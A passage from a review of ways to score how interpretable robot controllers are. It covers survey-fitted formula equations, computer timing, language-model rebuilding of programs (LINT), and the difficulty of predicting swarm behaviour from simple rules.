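An automatic search may try 100,000 candidate controllers, too many for people to read. Styrud and colleagues instead subtracted points for every node in a behavior tree. Other researchers have tried to build scores that track human understanding more closely than a count of parts does. They have fitted an equation to people's answers, timed a computer as it worked through each controller, and had language models read the controllers.

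### An equation fitted to people's answers

For *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues surveyed people about mathematical formulas. The results are relevant to controllers that contain formulas, such as Paleja and colleagues' driving trees, which have formulas in their leaves, but the survey did not include any controllers.

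A program generated 1,000 random formulas, each using up to four variables, a few constants and eight operations (addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, square roots, sines and cosines). Each respondent answered eight multiple-choice questions with four options each, and half of the questions tested simulatability. In one of these, respondents chose the value closest to the output of (5*x*₁ + 1) / cos(*x*₂ − 3.14) for *x*₁ = 8 and *x*₂ = 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the denominator is the cosine of 3.14, about −1, so the answer is −41. The wrong options were −410, 410 and −20.5.

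The other half tested decomposability, Lipton's term for whether a person can make sense of a model's separate parts. Respondents had to say how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it always has a value. The formula 5 sin^0.5(*x* − 3.14) doesn't always have a value for *x* between −1 and 1. At *x* = 0.5, for instance, it requires the square root of a negative number.

The researchers emailed students and faculty at their own institutions and posted the survey on Reddit and Twitter. In about 35 days they received 334 responses, or 2,672 answers, each with a confidence rating from 1 to 4. They multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If 90% of answers are right and the average confidence is 3, the score is 0.9 × 2/3 = 60%. It is also 60% if only 60% of answers are right but everyone is completely sure, so the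 score alone doesn't show how accurate people were. Tambwekar and colleagues' measure of prediction had the same weakness because it also combined confidence with correctness.

Next, the researchers grouped formulas that had the same four counts: total size, number of operations, number of non-arithmetic operations (such as sines and powers), and number of times one non-arithmetic operation sits directly inside another. They dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 groups, and fitted this equation:

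score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

Here is the calculation for two formulas of equal size:

| | (*a* + 2) × (*b* − 3) | sin(cos(*a* × *b* + 3)) |
|---|---|---|
| Size (variables, constants and operations) | 7 | 7 |
| Operations | 3 | 4 |
| Non-arithmetic operations | 0 | 2 |
| Nestings | 0 | 1 |
| Score | 79.1 − 1.4 − 1.5 = 76.2 | 79.1 − 1.4 − 2.0 − 6.8 − 4.5 = 64.4 |

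A size metric would rate these formulas as equally readable. According to the equation, adding "+ *c*" to a formula lowers its score by 0.9 points, while putting a sine directly inside a cosine lowers it by 8.6, about as much as nine or ten such additions. This agrees with Booth and colleagues' interviews, in which people complained more about particular connectives than about length.

The equation accounts for about half of the variation among the 73 groups (R² = 0.51 on the fitting data and 0.55 on held-out groups). The average error was 26%, so a gap of 12 points is weak evidence that people would find one formula easier than another. Some of this error is noise in the survey. If the true share of correct answers is 70%, the share in a group of ten answers will often differ from it by 14 points or more. The researchers pooled the two kinds of question, assuming that both indicate interpretability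 equally well. They also pooled experts with novices, because they had few respondents and the levels of expertise were unevenly spread. They don't report how well size alone would have predicted the answers, so the survey doesn't show how much the other three counts add.

The equation is also unreliable for long formulas. The survey's formulas had at most 31 parts. The equation gives an arithmetic formula with 67 parts a score of 49.2, slightly better than the 49.0 it gives sin(cos(sin(cos(*a*)))), which has five parts and would surely take less time to work out with a calculator.

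### Using the equation to guide a search

Virgolin and colleagues then used the equation in an evolutionary search for formulas with a small error on the data and a high score. For comparison, they ran the same search with small size in place of a high score. Each run evolved 1,000 formulas over 100 generations, with 50 runs for each of 13 data sets. The researchers kept the formulas with the best trade-offs from each run, ranked them from most accurate to most interpretable, and compared the two searches at the same rank.

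Among the more accurate formulas, those from the search guided by the equation had significantly smaller errors on new data in nine of the 13 data sets, but they were usually longer. In one artificial data set, the typical formula had 11 parts instead of eight, but it still got a lower penalty from the equation for being hard to read (11.4 points instead of 14.5) because it used fewer non-arithmetic operations.

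In a data set about airfoils, the typical formula had 13 parts instead of five, and the equation also gave it a higher penalty for being hard to read (5.5 instead of 2.3). Its error was 0.52 instead of 0.59, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. The search traded readability for accuracy by both measures of readability. Comparing formulas at the same rank doesn't hold readability constant, so part of the accuracy advantage probably comes from longer formulas. The researchers explain the advantage differently, saying that a score with four ingredients lets a greater variety of formulas survive the search.

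No new readers tested the formulas the search produced. Virgolin and colleagues inspected some themselves and judged the most complex ones to be at least as easy to interpret as those from the size-guided search. The search could also use exponentials and logarithms, which the survey hadn't covered, and the equation counted them the same way as sines. The researchers suggested extending the method to other models, such as decision trees. That would require a new survey, because a decision tree has no sines to count, and its difficulty may depend on other features, such as the length of a path or the wording of a test.

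### Timing a computer instead of a person

Kohler and colleagues used no human respondents. They fitted simpler controllers to imitate neural networks that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. These controllers were linear formulas, decision trees, "oblique" trees whose tests combine several readings, and small neural networks. The researchers fitted roughly 40,000 in all, about 35,000 for simple control tasks and the rest for simulated robots and Atari games.

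They then rewrote each controller as plain Python code that does one operation after another, a step they call unfolding. Ordinary software can do many multiplications at once, which hides how much computation a controller needs. Before unfolding, controllers of the same kind took almost the same time and space even when one had far more parameters than another. The researchers ran the unfolded controllers on identical processors and recorded the time per decision and the size in bytes.

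One unfolded controller drives a weak car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. It calculates a value for each action:

- push left: 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.63
- push right: −0.763 × position + 8.237 × velocity + 0.054

With a position of −0.5 and a velocity of 0.02, the values are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right. This takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons. A neural network needs more rounds of this arithmetic, while a decision tree usually needs only a few comparisons.

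Trees scored as more interpretable than neural networks when measured by time per decision. When measured by bytes, small networks could score better than trees with a similar number of parameters, because a computer has to store the whole tree but runs only one path through it. A small network gave the best balance of performance and interpretability for landing a simulated spacecraft, and a tree did for the game Pong. None of the simple controllers played well enough at Seaquest, a game described by 180 numbers.

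Unfolding makes the comparison between kinds of controller much fairer, but the time a computer takes doesn't always reflect the time a person would take. Python takes roughly as long to multiply 30.830 by 0.02 as to check whether 0.02 is greater than 0.01. A person can do the check at a glance but may need pencil and paper for the multiplication. The computer's times therefore probably understate how much easier trees are to work through by hand.

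Size in bytes can also be misleading. Replacing the program's two input labels, "s[0]" and "s[1]", with "position" and "velocity" makes its three formulas easier to read but adds 24 characters. Neither measure would reflect that the lunar-lander tree is easier to understand than the Ms. Pac-Man tree, whose features have no names.

### The "user studies" behind the measures

Kohler and colleagues state that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies. If so, the measures would meet Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition that a proxy should already have been validated with human readers. Kohler and colleagues cite one work for the claim that a tree's size affects how interpretable people find it, and three for the claim that trees are easier to understand than models made of equations. None of the four works appears to report a test with human readers.

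The source for tree size is *Selected techniques for data mining in medicine* (Lavrač, 1999), a review that includes doctors' opinions of automatically learned models. In one case, a program learned decision trees for diagnosing rheumatic diseases. The trees were significantly more accurate than medical experts, but a specialist found many of them unnatural and said that they "should give more information". The researchers explained that the program had pruned the trees to make them more accurate, and encouraged the specialist to put parts back. The specialist preferred the larger trees even though they were less accurate.

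Lavrač adds that doctors typically disliked short trees and short rules because these used too few facts about the patient. They preferred a method that listed how much every available fact counted for or against a diagnosis. This supports the claim that size affects people's opinions, but the effect is the opposite of what Kohler and colleagues assume when they treat fewer bytes as more interpretable.

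The specialist may have understood the small trees but not trusted them. Similarly, an engineer might be able to predict every action from the foraging robot's three rules but refuse to run the robot because the rules never mention the battery. Trust and simulatability can therefore favor controllers of different sizes, so a single "interpretability" score can't measure both.

A 2020 crowdsourcing study by Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim gives some support to the specialist's side. From about 3,000 judgments of learned rules, they found no strong preference for simple rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains. One explanation they considered is the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a detailed description more probable than a general one that includes it. Participants judged how plausible the rules were, so the results don't show which rules people could apply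 correctly.

The three works cited for trees against equations are about whether models suit their users, but not about tests of those users:

- Freitas, Wieser and Apweiler (2010), in *On the Importance of Comprehensible Classification Models for Protein Function Prediction*, review ways of presenting models to biologists. They appeal to "a reasonable consensus" that decision trees and rule sets are more comprehensible than neural networks. They also state that tests combining several variables are harder for biologists to interpret, because they involve equations.
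- Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues (2011), in *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective*, propose a framework for judging models by accuracy, comprehensibility and agreement with what experts already know. They applied a new measure of that agreement to credit scoring and to predicting which customers will leave a company. Their abstract mentions no experiment with readers.
- Verbeke and colleagues' 2011 paper, which is also a chapter of a doctoral thesis (Verbeke (2012), in *Profit driven data mining in massive customer networks*), compares methods for predicting which telephone customers will leave. It judges comprehensibility mainly by counting rules. On the original data, for example, the method called Ripper produced about six rules on average and the method called C4.5 about 21.

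The last of these is circular if the earlier work ranked models by their number of rules, because agreement with it would then show only that bytes and seconds agree with another size metric. Verbeke also gives a reason to be careful with such rankings. One of Ripper's small rule sets predicted that, of two otherwise identical customers, the one who paid less for international calls would leave. Verbeke thought users would probably reject these rules, however few, because they contradict common sense.

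Experiments with human readers partly support these measures. Piltaver and colleagues found that path length tracked how long readers took to reach one answer, and the number of leaves tracked how difficult the whole tree was, so both measures are sensible for comparing decision trees with each other. Silva and Paleja's group also found that people preferred trees to neural networks for working out a decision.

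There is no similar support for the ranking by size, in which a small network can rank above a tree. Nobody seems to have asked people to read a compact network and a large tree in full and then tested their understanding. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* did test people and would have been a better check than the works cited. It includes a format made of weighted sums, which is closer to a linear controller than ordinary rules are. The Ms. Pac-Man experiments, which borrowed from Kohler and colleagues' protocol, gave people only one tree, so they can't show whether either measure tracks human performance.

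As another check on their measures, the researchers found that neural network controllers with longer decision times and larger sizes also took longer to verify, meaning that a program needed more time to prove facts about them. This helps anyone who wants to prove that a robot is safe. But it compares one computer measurement with another, and the capture-the-flag experiments show that people can do badly at a question that a computer can settle exactly.

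### Language models that describe and rebuild a program

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, used a language model as the reader. Their score, called LINT, is based on the idea that if a program is easy to understand, someone should be able to describe it well enough for another person to write it again. The procedure has four steps:

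1. A language model receives the program and a description of the programming language, and writes an explanation in ordinary English. Its instructions forbid it to go through the code line by line or to use programming jargon.
2. Another copy of the model checks the explanation for jargon. If it finds any, the first copy writes a new one.
3. A third copy receives only the explanation and the description of the programming language, and tries to write the program. It gets five attempts.
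4. The researchers compare how the original and the rebuilt programs behave, and keep the best result of the five.

The explanation must be restricted because the model could otherwise describe a neural network by listing all its weights. The copy could then rebuild the network exactly, even though a person would understand neither the list nor the network.

Suppose the explanation of the foraging controller is "The robot looks for food, carries it home and turns away from obstacles." A model rebuilding the controller from this might put the rule about carrying food before the rule about obstacles. The two controllers would differ in only one of the four situations, when the robot has food and an obstacle is ahead. If the four situations are equally common, the controllers agree 75% of the time. If the one where they differ arises in only 2% of steps, they agree 98% of the time, although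 the rebuilt robot would drive into obstacles while carrying food. A high LINT score is therefore possible despite a serious misunderstanding of a rare situation.

### Testing the score on obscured programs

Bashir and colleagues needed programs they could assume were hard to read, so for ten small programming problems, such as sorting or finding prime numbers, they compared a normal solution with a winning entry from a contest for the most unreadable code. The language model GPT-4 rebuilt every normal program perfectly and none of the contest entries. The score can therefore separate extremes. But people wrote the contest entries to baffle readers, so this result is little evidence of whether the score could distinguish a behavior tree of 10 nodes from one of 30.

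A second test comes closer to robot controllers. It used programs that play MicroRTS, a strategy game in which each player gathers resources, trains units and attacks the opponent. An automatic search produced 20 of the programs, and people wrote another ten. The researchers lengthened each program with lines that didn't change what it did, and repeated the whole procedure.

| Programs | Measure | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
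|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 from automatic search | Lines added | 0 | 10 | 23 |
| | Same action chosen | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| | Same match result | 84.0% | 70.5% | 49.0% |
| 10 written by people | Lines added | 0 | 38 | 71 |
| | Same action chosen | 98% | 92% | 85% |
| | Same match result | 95% | 84% | 80% |

Different programs often choose the same action, such as sending workers to gather resources, so the percentages have to be compared with a baseline. When the researchers compared each of the 20 searched programs with another picked at random, the two chose the same action 73.3% of the time and got the same match result 61.5% of the time. With 23 useless lines added, the rebuilt programs resembled the originals no more closely than a random program from the same collection did, so GPT-4's explanations had lost practically everything specific to the program.

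GPT-4 clearly did worse with longer programs than with shorter versions that behave identically, so the difference comes from the extra text. This comparison is close to an experiment on size that nobody has run with decision trees and human readers. People might skip the useless lines, or they might give up sooner.

No people took part in either test. Bashir and colleagues assume that more obscured programs are harder for people to read, and write that user studies "should still be the gold standard". Their assumption is very plausible for their extreme cases, but it needs testing for ordinary differences between controllers.

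One of their examples shows how a misreading can go unnoticed. In the programming language for MicroRTS, a unit keeps the first order it receives, so earlier lines take priority, as in the foraging robot's rule set. One original program trained workers inside an extra loop, which gave training the highest priority. The rebuilt program lacked this loop and could in principle have spent its resources on something else first, but early in the game the player lacked the resources or the means to carry out any of the alternatives, so the two programs behaved identically. Someone who plans to change the program would need to know about the priority, but the comparison of behavior gave the rebuilt program a perfect score even though it lacked that priority.

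Bashir and colleagues also warn that a language model may know more about a game than the people meant to learn from the program, or less about an unusual programming language. They advise against using LINT as a search objective, because the search might find programs that models can pass to each other in a form that people can't use. A search that minimizes nodes carries the same risk when it moves everything into a few complicated ones, but the problem would be harder to notice with LINT.

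The score also depends on which model reads the program. Useless lines would probably mislead a stronger model than GPT-4 less often, so the same program would score higher without being any easier for people to understand. Once a model can rebuild nearly everything, the scores bunch together near 100%, as the students' scores did on the easy statecharts. Researchers would need to use the same model version for every controller they compare, and even then the ranking might change with another model.

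Kohler and colleagues considered using LINT in 2025 but decided against it because querying language models is too slow for tens of thousands of controllers. LINT compares the behavior of two programs, but they describe it as measuring a model's perplexity, or how surprising a piece of text is to the model. Their paper doesn't test the score against human readers either.

Such a test could use existing data, because people have already read many rule sets and formulas under controlled conditions. A researcher could calculate all of these scores for Lage and colleagues' rule sets and see which ones match the recorded response times. The hardest case would be the rule sets with newly defined concepts. These concepts made the lines shorter but slowed people down, so a score that only rewards shorter lines would wrongly rate those rule sets as easier to read.

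## Predicting a whole swarm from one robot's controller

The computer scores and nearly all the experiments with people concern a controller that works alone. In a swarm, every robot may run the same short controller, but what each one senses depends on where the others have gone. So someone who can predict each robot's next action from its sensor readings may still be unable to predict what the group will do.

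### Twenty foraging robots at one nest

The foraging controller has only four possible inputs, and a careful reader can give the correct action for each. If twenty robots share one nest, each treats the other nineteen as obstacles. A robot carrying food meets others arriving and leaving, and the first rule makes it turn away even when it is almost home. The reader can predict this too, but the four input-action pairs don't show how often it will happen or whether the robots at the nest will ever get out of one another's way.

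If a robot working alone takes 120 seconds to find a piece of food and bring it to the nest, twenty robots that never met would deliver ten pieces a minute. If each of the other nineteen robots adds six seconds of turning to a trip, the trip takes 234 seconds and the swarm delivers about five pieces a minute. If the robots block the nest completely, deliveries stop. All three swarms run the same three rules, but the delay depends on the width of the nest, the size of the robots and how far ahead they detect obstacles, none of which appears in the controller.

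A reader can't predict the swarm by listing every case either. Twenty robots with four possible inputs each have 4²⁰ input combinations, about 1.1 trillion, even before considering their positions.

For their 2021 framework, Coppola and colleagues collected training data from simulated swarms of up to 30 robots for gathering tasks, but only up to 20 for foraging, to limit congestion at the nest.

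### A controller made of four wheel speeds

An even smaller controller shows how far the group's behavior can be from anything in the rules. Gauci, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, studied aggregation, the task of gathering scattered robots into one cluster. They used e-pucks, round two-wheeled robots about 7.4 centimeters across. Each robot has one sensor, which detects only whether another robot is straight ahead, and it has no memory. The whole controller is four wheel speeds, where 1 is full speed forward (12.8 centimeters per second) and −1 is full speed backward:

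| Robot straight ahead? | Left wheel | Right wheel | Resulting movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | −0.7 | −1 | backs around a circle with a radius of 14.45 cm, taking a little over 8 seconds per lap |
| yes | 1 | −1 | spins clockwise on the spot, taking about 1.25 seconds per turn |

This controller is two rules, or a decision tree with three nodes. Anyone who has seen the table can predict a robot's next action perfectly. Forty such robots gather into a single dense cluster, but a reader might reasonably guess that they would circle and spin roughly where they started, because neither action drives a robot toward another one.

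The simplest case is one moving robot and one that stands still. The moving robot backs around its circle until the other robot comes into its line of sight. It then spins until it no longer sees the other robot, and starts circling again. The spin has changed the direction it faces, so it now circles around a new center, slightly closer to the other robot. If *d* is the distance from the old center to the other robot, *R* is the radius of the circle and *r* is the radius of the other robot, the new distance is

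*d*′ = √(*d*² − 4*Rr*)

With *d* = 50 centimeters, *R* = 14.45 and *r* = 3.7, the new distance is √(2,500 − 214), or about 47.8 centimeters. The robots are close enough to touch after at most ten laps, which take less than a minute and a half. If they start 100 centimeters apart, they can need 45 laps, or more than six minutes. A reader could in principle work this out from the wheel speeds and the shape of the robot, but Gauci and colleagues used mathematical software to simplify the formula.

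### Simulations, proofs and forty real robots

Gauci and colleagues found the controller by searching through candidates, not by reasoning about the group. They tried 21 values for each of the four speeds, or 194,481 controllers, and ran each in 100 simulations of ten robots. They also found that robots do worse if they drive straight at any robot they see, which the researchers call somewhat counter-intuitive.

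In one version of that more obvious strategy, a robot spins until it sees another robot, then drives straight toward it. Two robots that do this always meet. Three may not, if they start in a row with each only just within sensor range of the next. The middle robot drives toward whichever neighbor it sees first and out of range of the other, which spins alone forever. A reader who correctly predicted that two robots would meet would be wrong to predict the same for these three.

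For their own controller, Gauci and colleagues proved that a moving robot always reaches a stationary robot or a round stationary cluster, and that two moving robots always meet. They could not analyze larger groups rigorously, so they relied on simulations. All 100 simulations at each swarm size, from 100 to 1,000 robots in steps of 100, ended in a single cluster. The curve they fitted to the clustering times gives about five minutes for 100 robots and 39 minutes for 1,000.

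They also proved that if the sensor has a limited range, no controller of this kind can guarantee that the robots gather. In simulations with 100 robots, reducing the range to 30% of the greatest possible starting distance made almost no difference. At 10%, the typical swarm ended up nearly as scattered as it had begun. The four wheel speeds were the same in both cases, so no one can predict the outcome by reading them.

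Finally, they ran 30 trials of 15 minutes each with 40 real e-pucks. All 40 robots formed one cluster in 27 trials, and all but one did in two others. In the remaining trial, the robots formed clusters of 25 and 15, which merged about three minutes after the researchers restarted the robots. On average, the largest cluster contained 98.6% of the robots. *Evolving aggregation behaviours in multi-robot systems with binary sensors* describes an earlier version of the work, from 2012, in which Gauci, Chen and colleagues got 86–89% of 20 e-pucks to gather within ten minutes.

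The 2014 trials also showed that whole clusters move. Robots on the edge of a cluster keep shifting around it until they reach a side from which they can see another cluster. As many robots do this, the whole cluster slowly moves toward the other one. Gauci and colleagues learned about this movement by watching the robots, and they compare it to convection.

### Conjectures about the same controller

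The simulations and trials suggested that any number of robots would always gather. Daymude, Harasha and colleagues (2021), in *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation*, extended the work and proved that this is false for more than three. They constructed a deadlock, an arrangement that the robots can never leave. Place two robots back to back. Each faces away from its partner and sees nobody, so it tries to back up and pushes against the partner, which pushes equally hard the other way. Several such pairs in a row will stay there forever without seeing one another. (If the number of robots is odd, one group of three can block itself in the same way.)

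Real robots escape the jam because their wheels slip and their collisions are never perfectly balanced. A reader who applied the rules but ignored the slipping would wrongly predict a permanent jam.

Aaron Becker had conjectured that robots starting in a symmetrical ring would circle one another indefinitely without gathering. Daymude and colleagues simulated rings of 3, 5 and 10 robots, and all of them contracted almost as tightly as possible, although the robots in small swarms kept touching and moving apart.

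Predictions about changes to the robots are also hard to extend from small groups to large ones. Daymude and colleagues proved that a sensor with a wider field of view helps one moving robot reach a stationary one sooner. In simulations of larger swarms, a slightly wider view also helped, but a very wide one could slow the swarm down because the robots saw one another most of the time and mainly spun on the spot.

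Neither conjecture comes from a controlled experiment on understanding, so they don't show how often experts are wrong. But these researchers knew the robots well and could see the whole controller, which was about as small as a controller can be, so its size was not what made the group hard to predict.

### Reading a behavior tree in a swarm

In many papers, swarm researchers praise behavior trees as readable, and some link this to predicting the group's behavior. In their 2018 kilobot paper, Jones and colleagues write that evolved controllers are often difficult to understand, "limiting our ability to predict swarm behaviour", and propose behavior trees as a remedy. A tree does help with one part of this problem, the decisions of a single robot.

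Coppola and colleagues point out that a behavior tree gives the robot's action in each situation, but not the situation the robot will be in afterwards. It also doesn't show how a robot's own aims contribute to the swarm's performance. They therefore ask for careful analysis and experiments even when the tree is readable.

Their framework supplies both missing parts as models learned from 500 simulations in which the robots ran random controllers. One model is a neural network that estimates the swarm's performance from the share of robots in each local situation, such as having no neighbors or two. The other gives the probability that a robot moves from one situation to another, through its own action or because of what happens around it. The researchers can then check for deadlocks and livelocks, in which the swarm keeps changing but never reaches its goal.

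In one of their foraging simulations, robots at the nest decide whether to go out based on how much the food store has changed. The controller keeps a robot at the nest in seven of the 30 situations it can sense. Six of these usually resolve themselves, because other robots bring food or the robots at the nest eat some, which changes the reading. The seventh is the largest drop in food that the sensor can register. If every robot senses it at once, none leaves and the swarm never recovers. A reader of the controller could find the rule that causes this, but would also have to think of the case in which all the robots sense the same drop. People did poorly at this kind of search for bad outcomes in the capture-the-flag experiments.

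Another result would be harder to foresee. In one gathering task, Coppola and colleagues made the robots always drive forward, so the controller could choose only how sharply they turned. The search still found a controller with which robots came to a stop, by driving toward one another until the built-in collision avoidance pushed back as hard as they drove forward. No entry in the controller's table means "stop", so to predict this, someone would have to know how collision avoidance works and imagine two robots meeting.

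Coppola and colleagues warn that their framework's checks may not find every deadlock or livelock, and the quality of the models depends on the simulations behind them. They also cite earlier work that used a robot's state machine to predict how a swarm behaves over time. In such cases the small controller is useful as input to a calculation, whether or not a person can foresee the result by reading it.

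### Experiments with people

A search of the preprint server arXiv for experiments in which people read a swarm robot's controller and predicted the group's behavior found none. This was a single search of one database, so such an experiment may exist elsewhere. The search did return experiments in which people work with swarms in other ways:

- In *From One to Many* (2024), people tried to keep robots inside a small arena using a single button. The robots moved at random, and the number of moving robots varied from 1 to 15.
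- In *Freehand Sketching for End-User Programming of Robot Swarms* (2026), 20 people drew formations and watched real robots arrange themselves accordingly.
- In *Fluidic Body* (2026), people steered a swarm in virtual reality using two different methods, after about ten minutes of practice with each.

All of these concern people directing or supervising robots, and none required them to work out a group's behavior from its rules.

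The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025), in which people predicted the actions of single agents. The researchers wrote ten state machines for an agent that moves around a 10-by-10 grid containing walls and colored blocks. Some machines made the agent patrol back and forth, while others had it plan a route to a green block and carry it to a corner. Participants never saw the code. They watched three examples of an agent's behavior and the first 20 steps of a new run, then predicted its next five actions. At each step, the agent could move in one of four directions, stay put or interact with a block.

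The task combines inferring the rule from examples with predicting a short rollout. Jha and colleagues show people's accuracy only in charts, and compare it with that of their own system, ROTE. ROTE uses a language model to write programs that could explain the agent's past actions, then favors the ones that fit best. Its best version predicted about 52% of the state machines' actions correctly over several steps. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's (p = 0.17), but this doesn't establish that the two were equally accurate.

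A random guess among six actions is right 17% of the time. But if an agent walks back and forth along a row of ten cells, making nine moves each way, someone who always predicts that it will keep repeating its last move gets 67% of the next five actions right on average.

In a related study, Jha and colleagues asked ten people to act out the same scripts, and 25 others to predict what those people would do next. The human predictors did much better than ROTE on scripts with an obvious purpose, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, and on patrolling the grid clockwise. ROTE did better on some repetitive patterns, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. If people rely on recognizing a purpose, they may have particular trouble predicting Gauci and colleagues' robots, because none of them ever heads for another robot.

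The study can't show whether people predict smaller state machines better. Jha and colleagues report that ROTE's predictions were more accurate when its programs were shorter, but a language model wrote those programs, and no one tested whether people could read them. Participants also watched only one agent at a time, so they never had to consider how several agents would affect one another.

An experiment on swarms could use the e-puck controller. One set of participants would see its two rules and a picture of 40 scattered robots, and choose whether the robots will form one cluster, form several, spread out or stay as they are. Another set would see only the picture. If both sets did equally well, reading the rules would not have helped them predict the outcome. Repeating the question with two, ten and 40 robots would show how quickly prediction gets harder as the swarm grows while the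 controller stays the same size. The experimenter could test the effect of controller size separately by asking participants to predict a swarm's behavior from the long and short versions of Jones and colleagues' frisbee tree.
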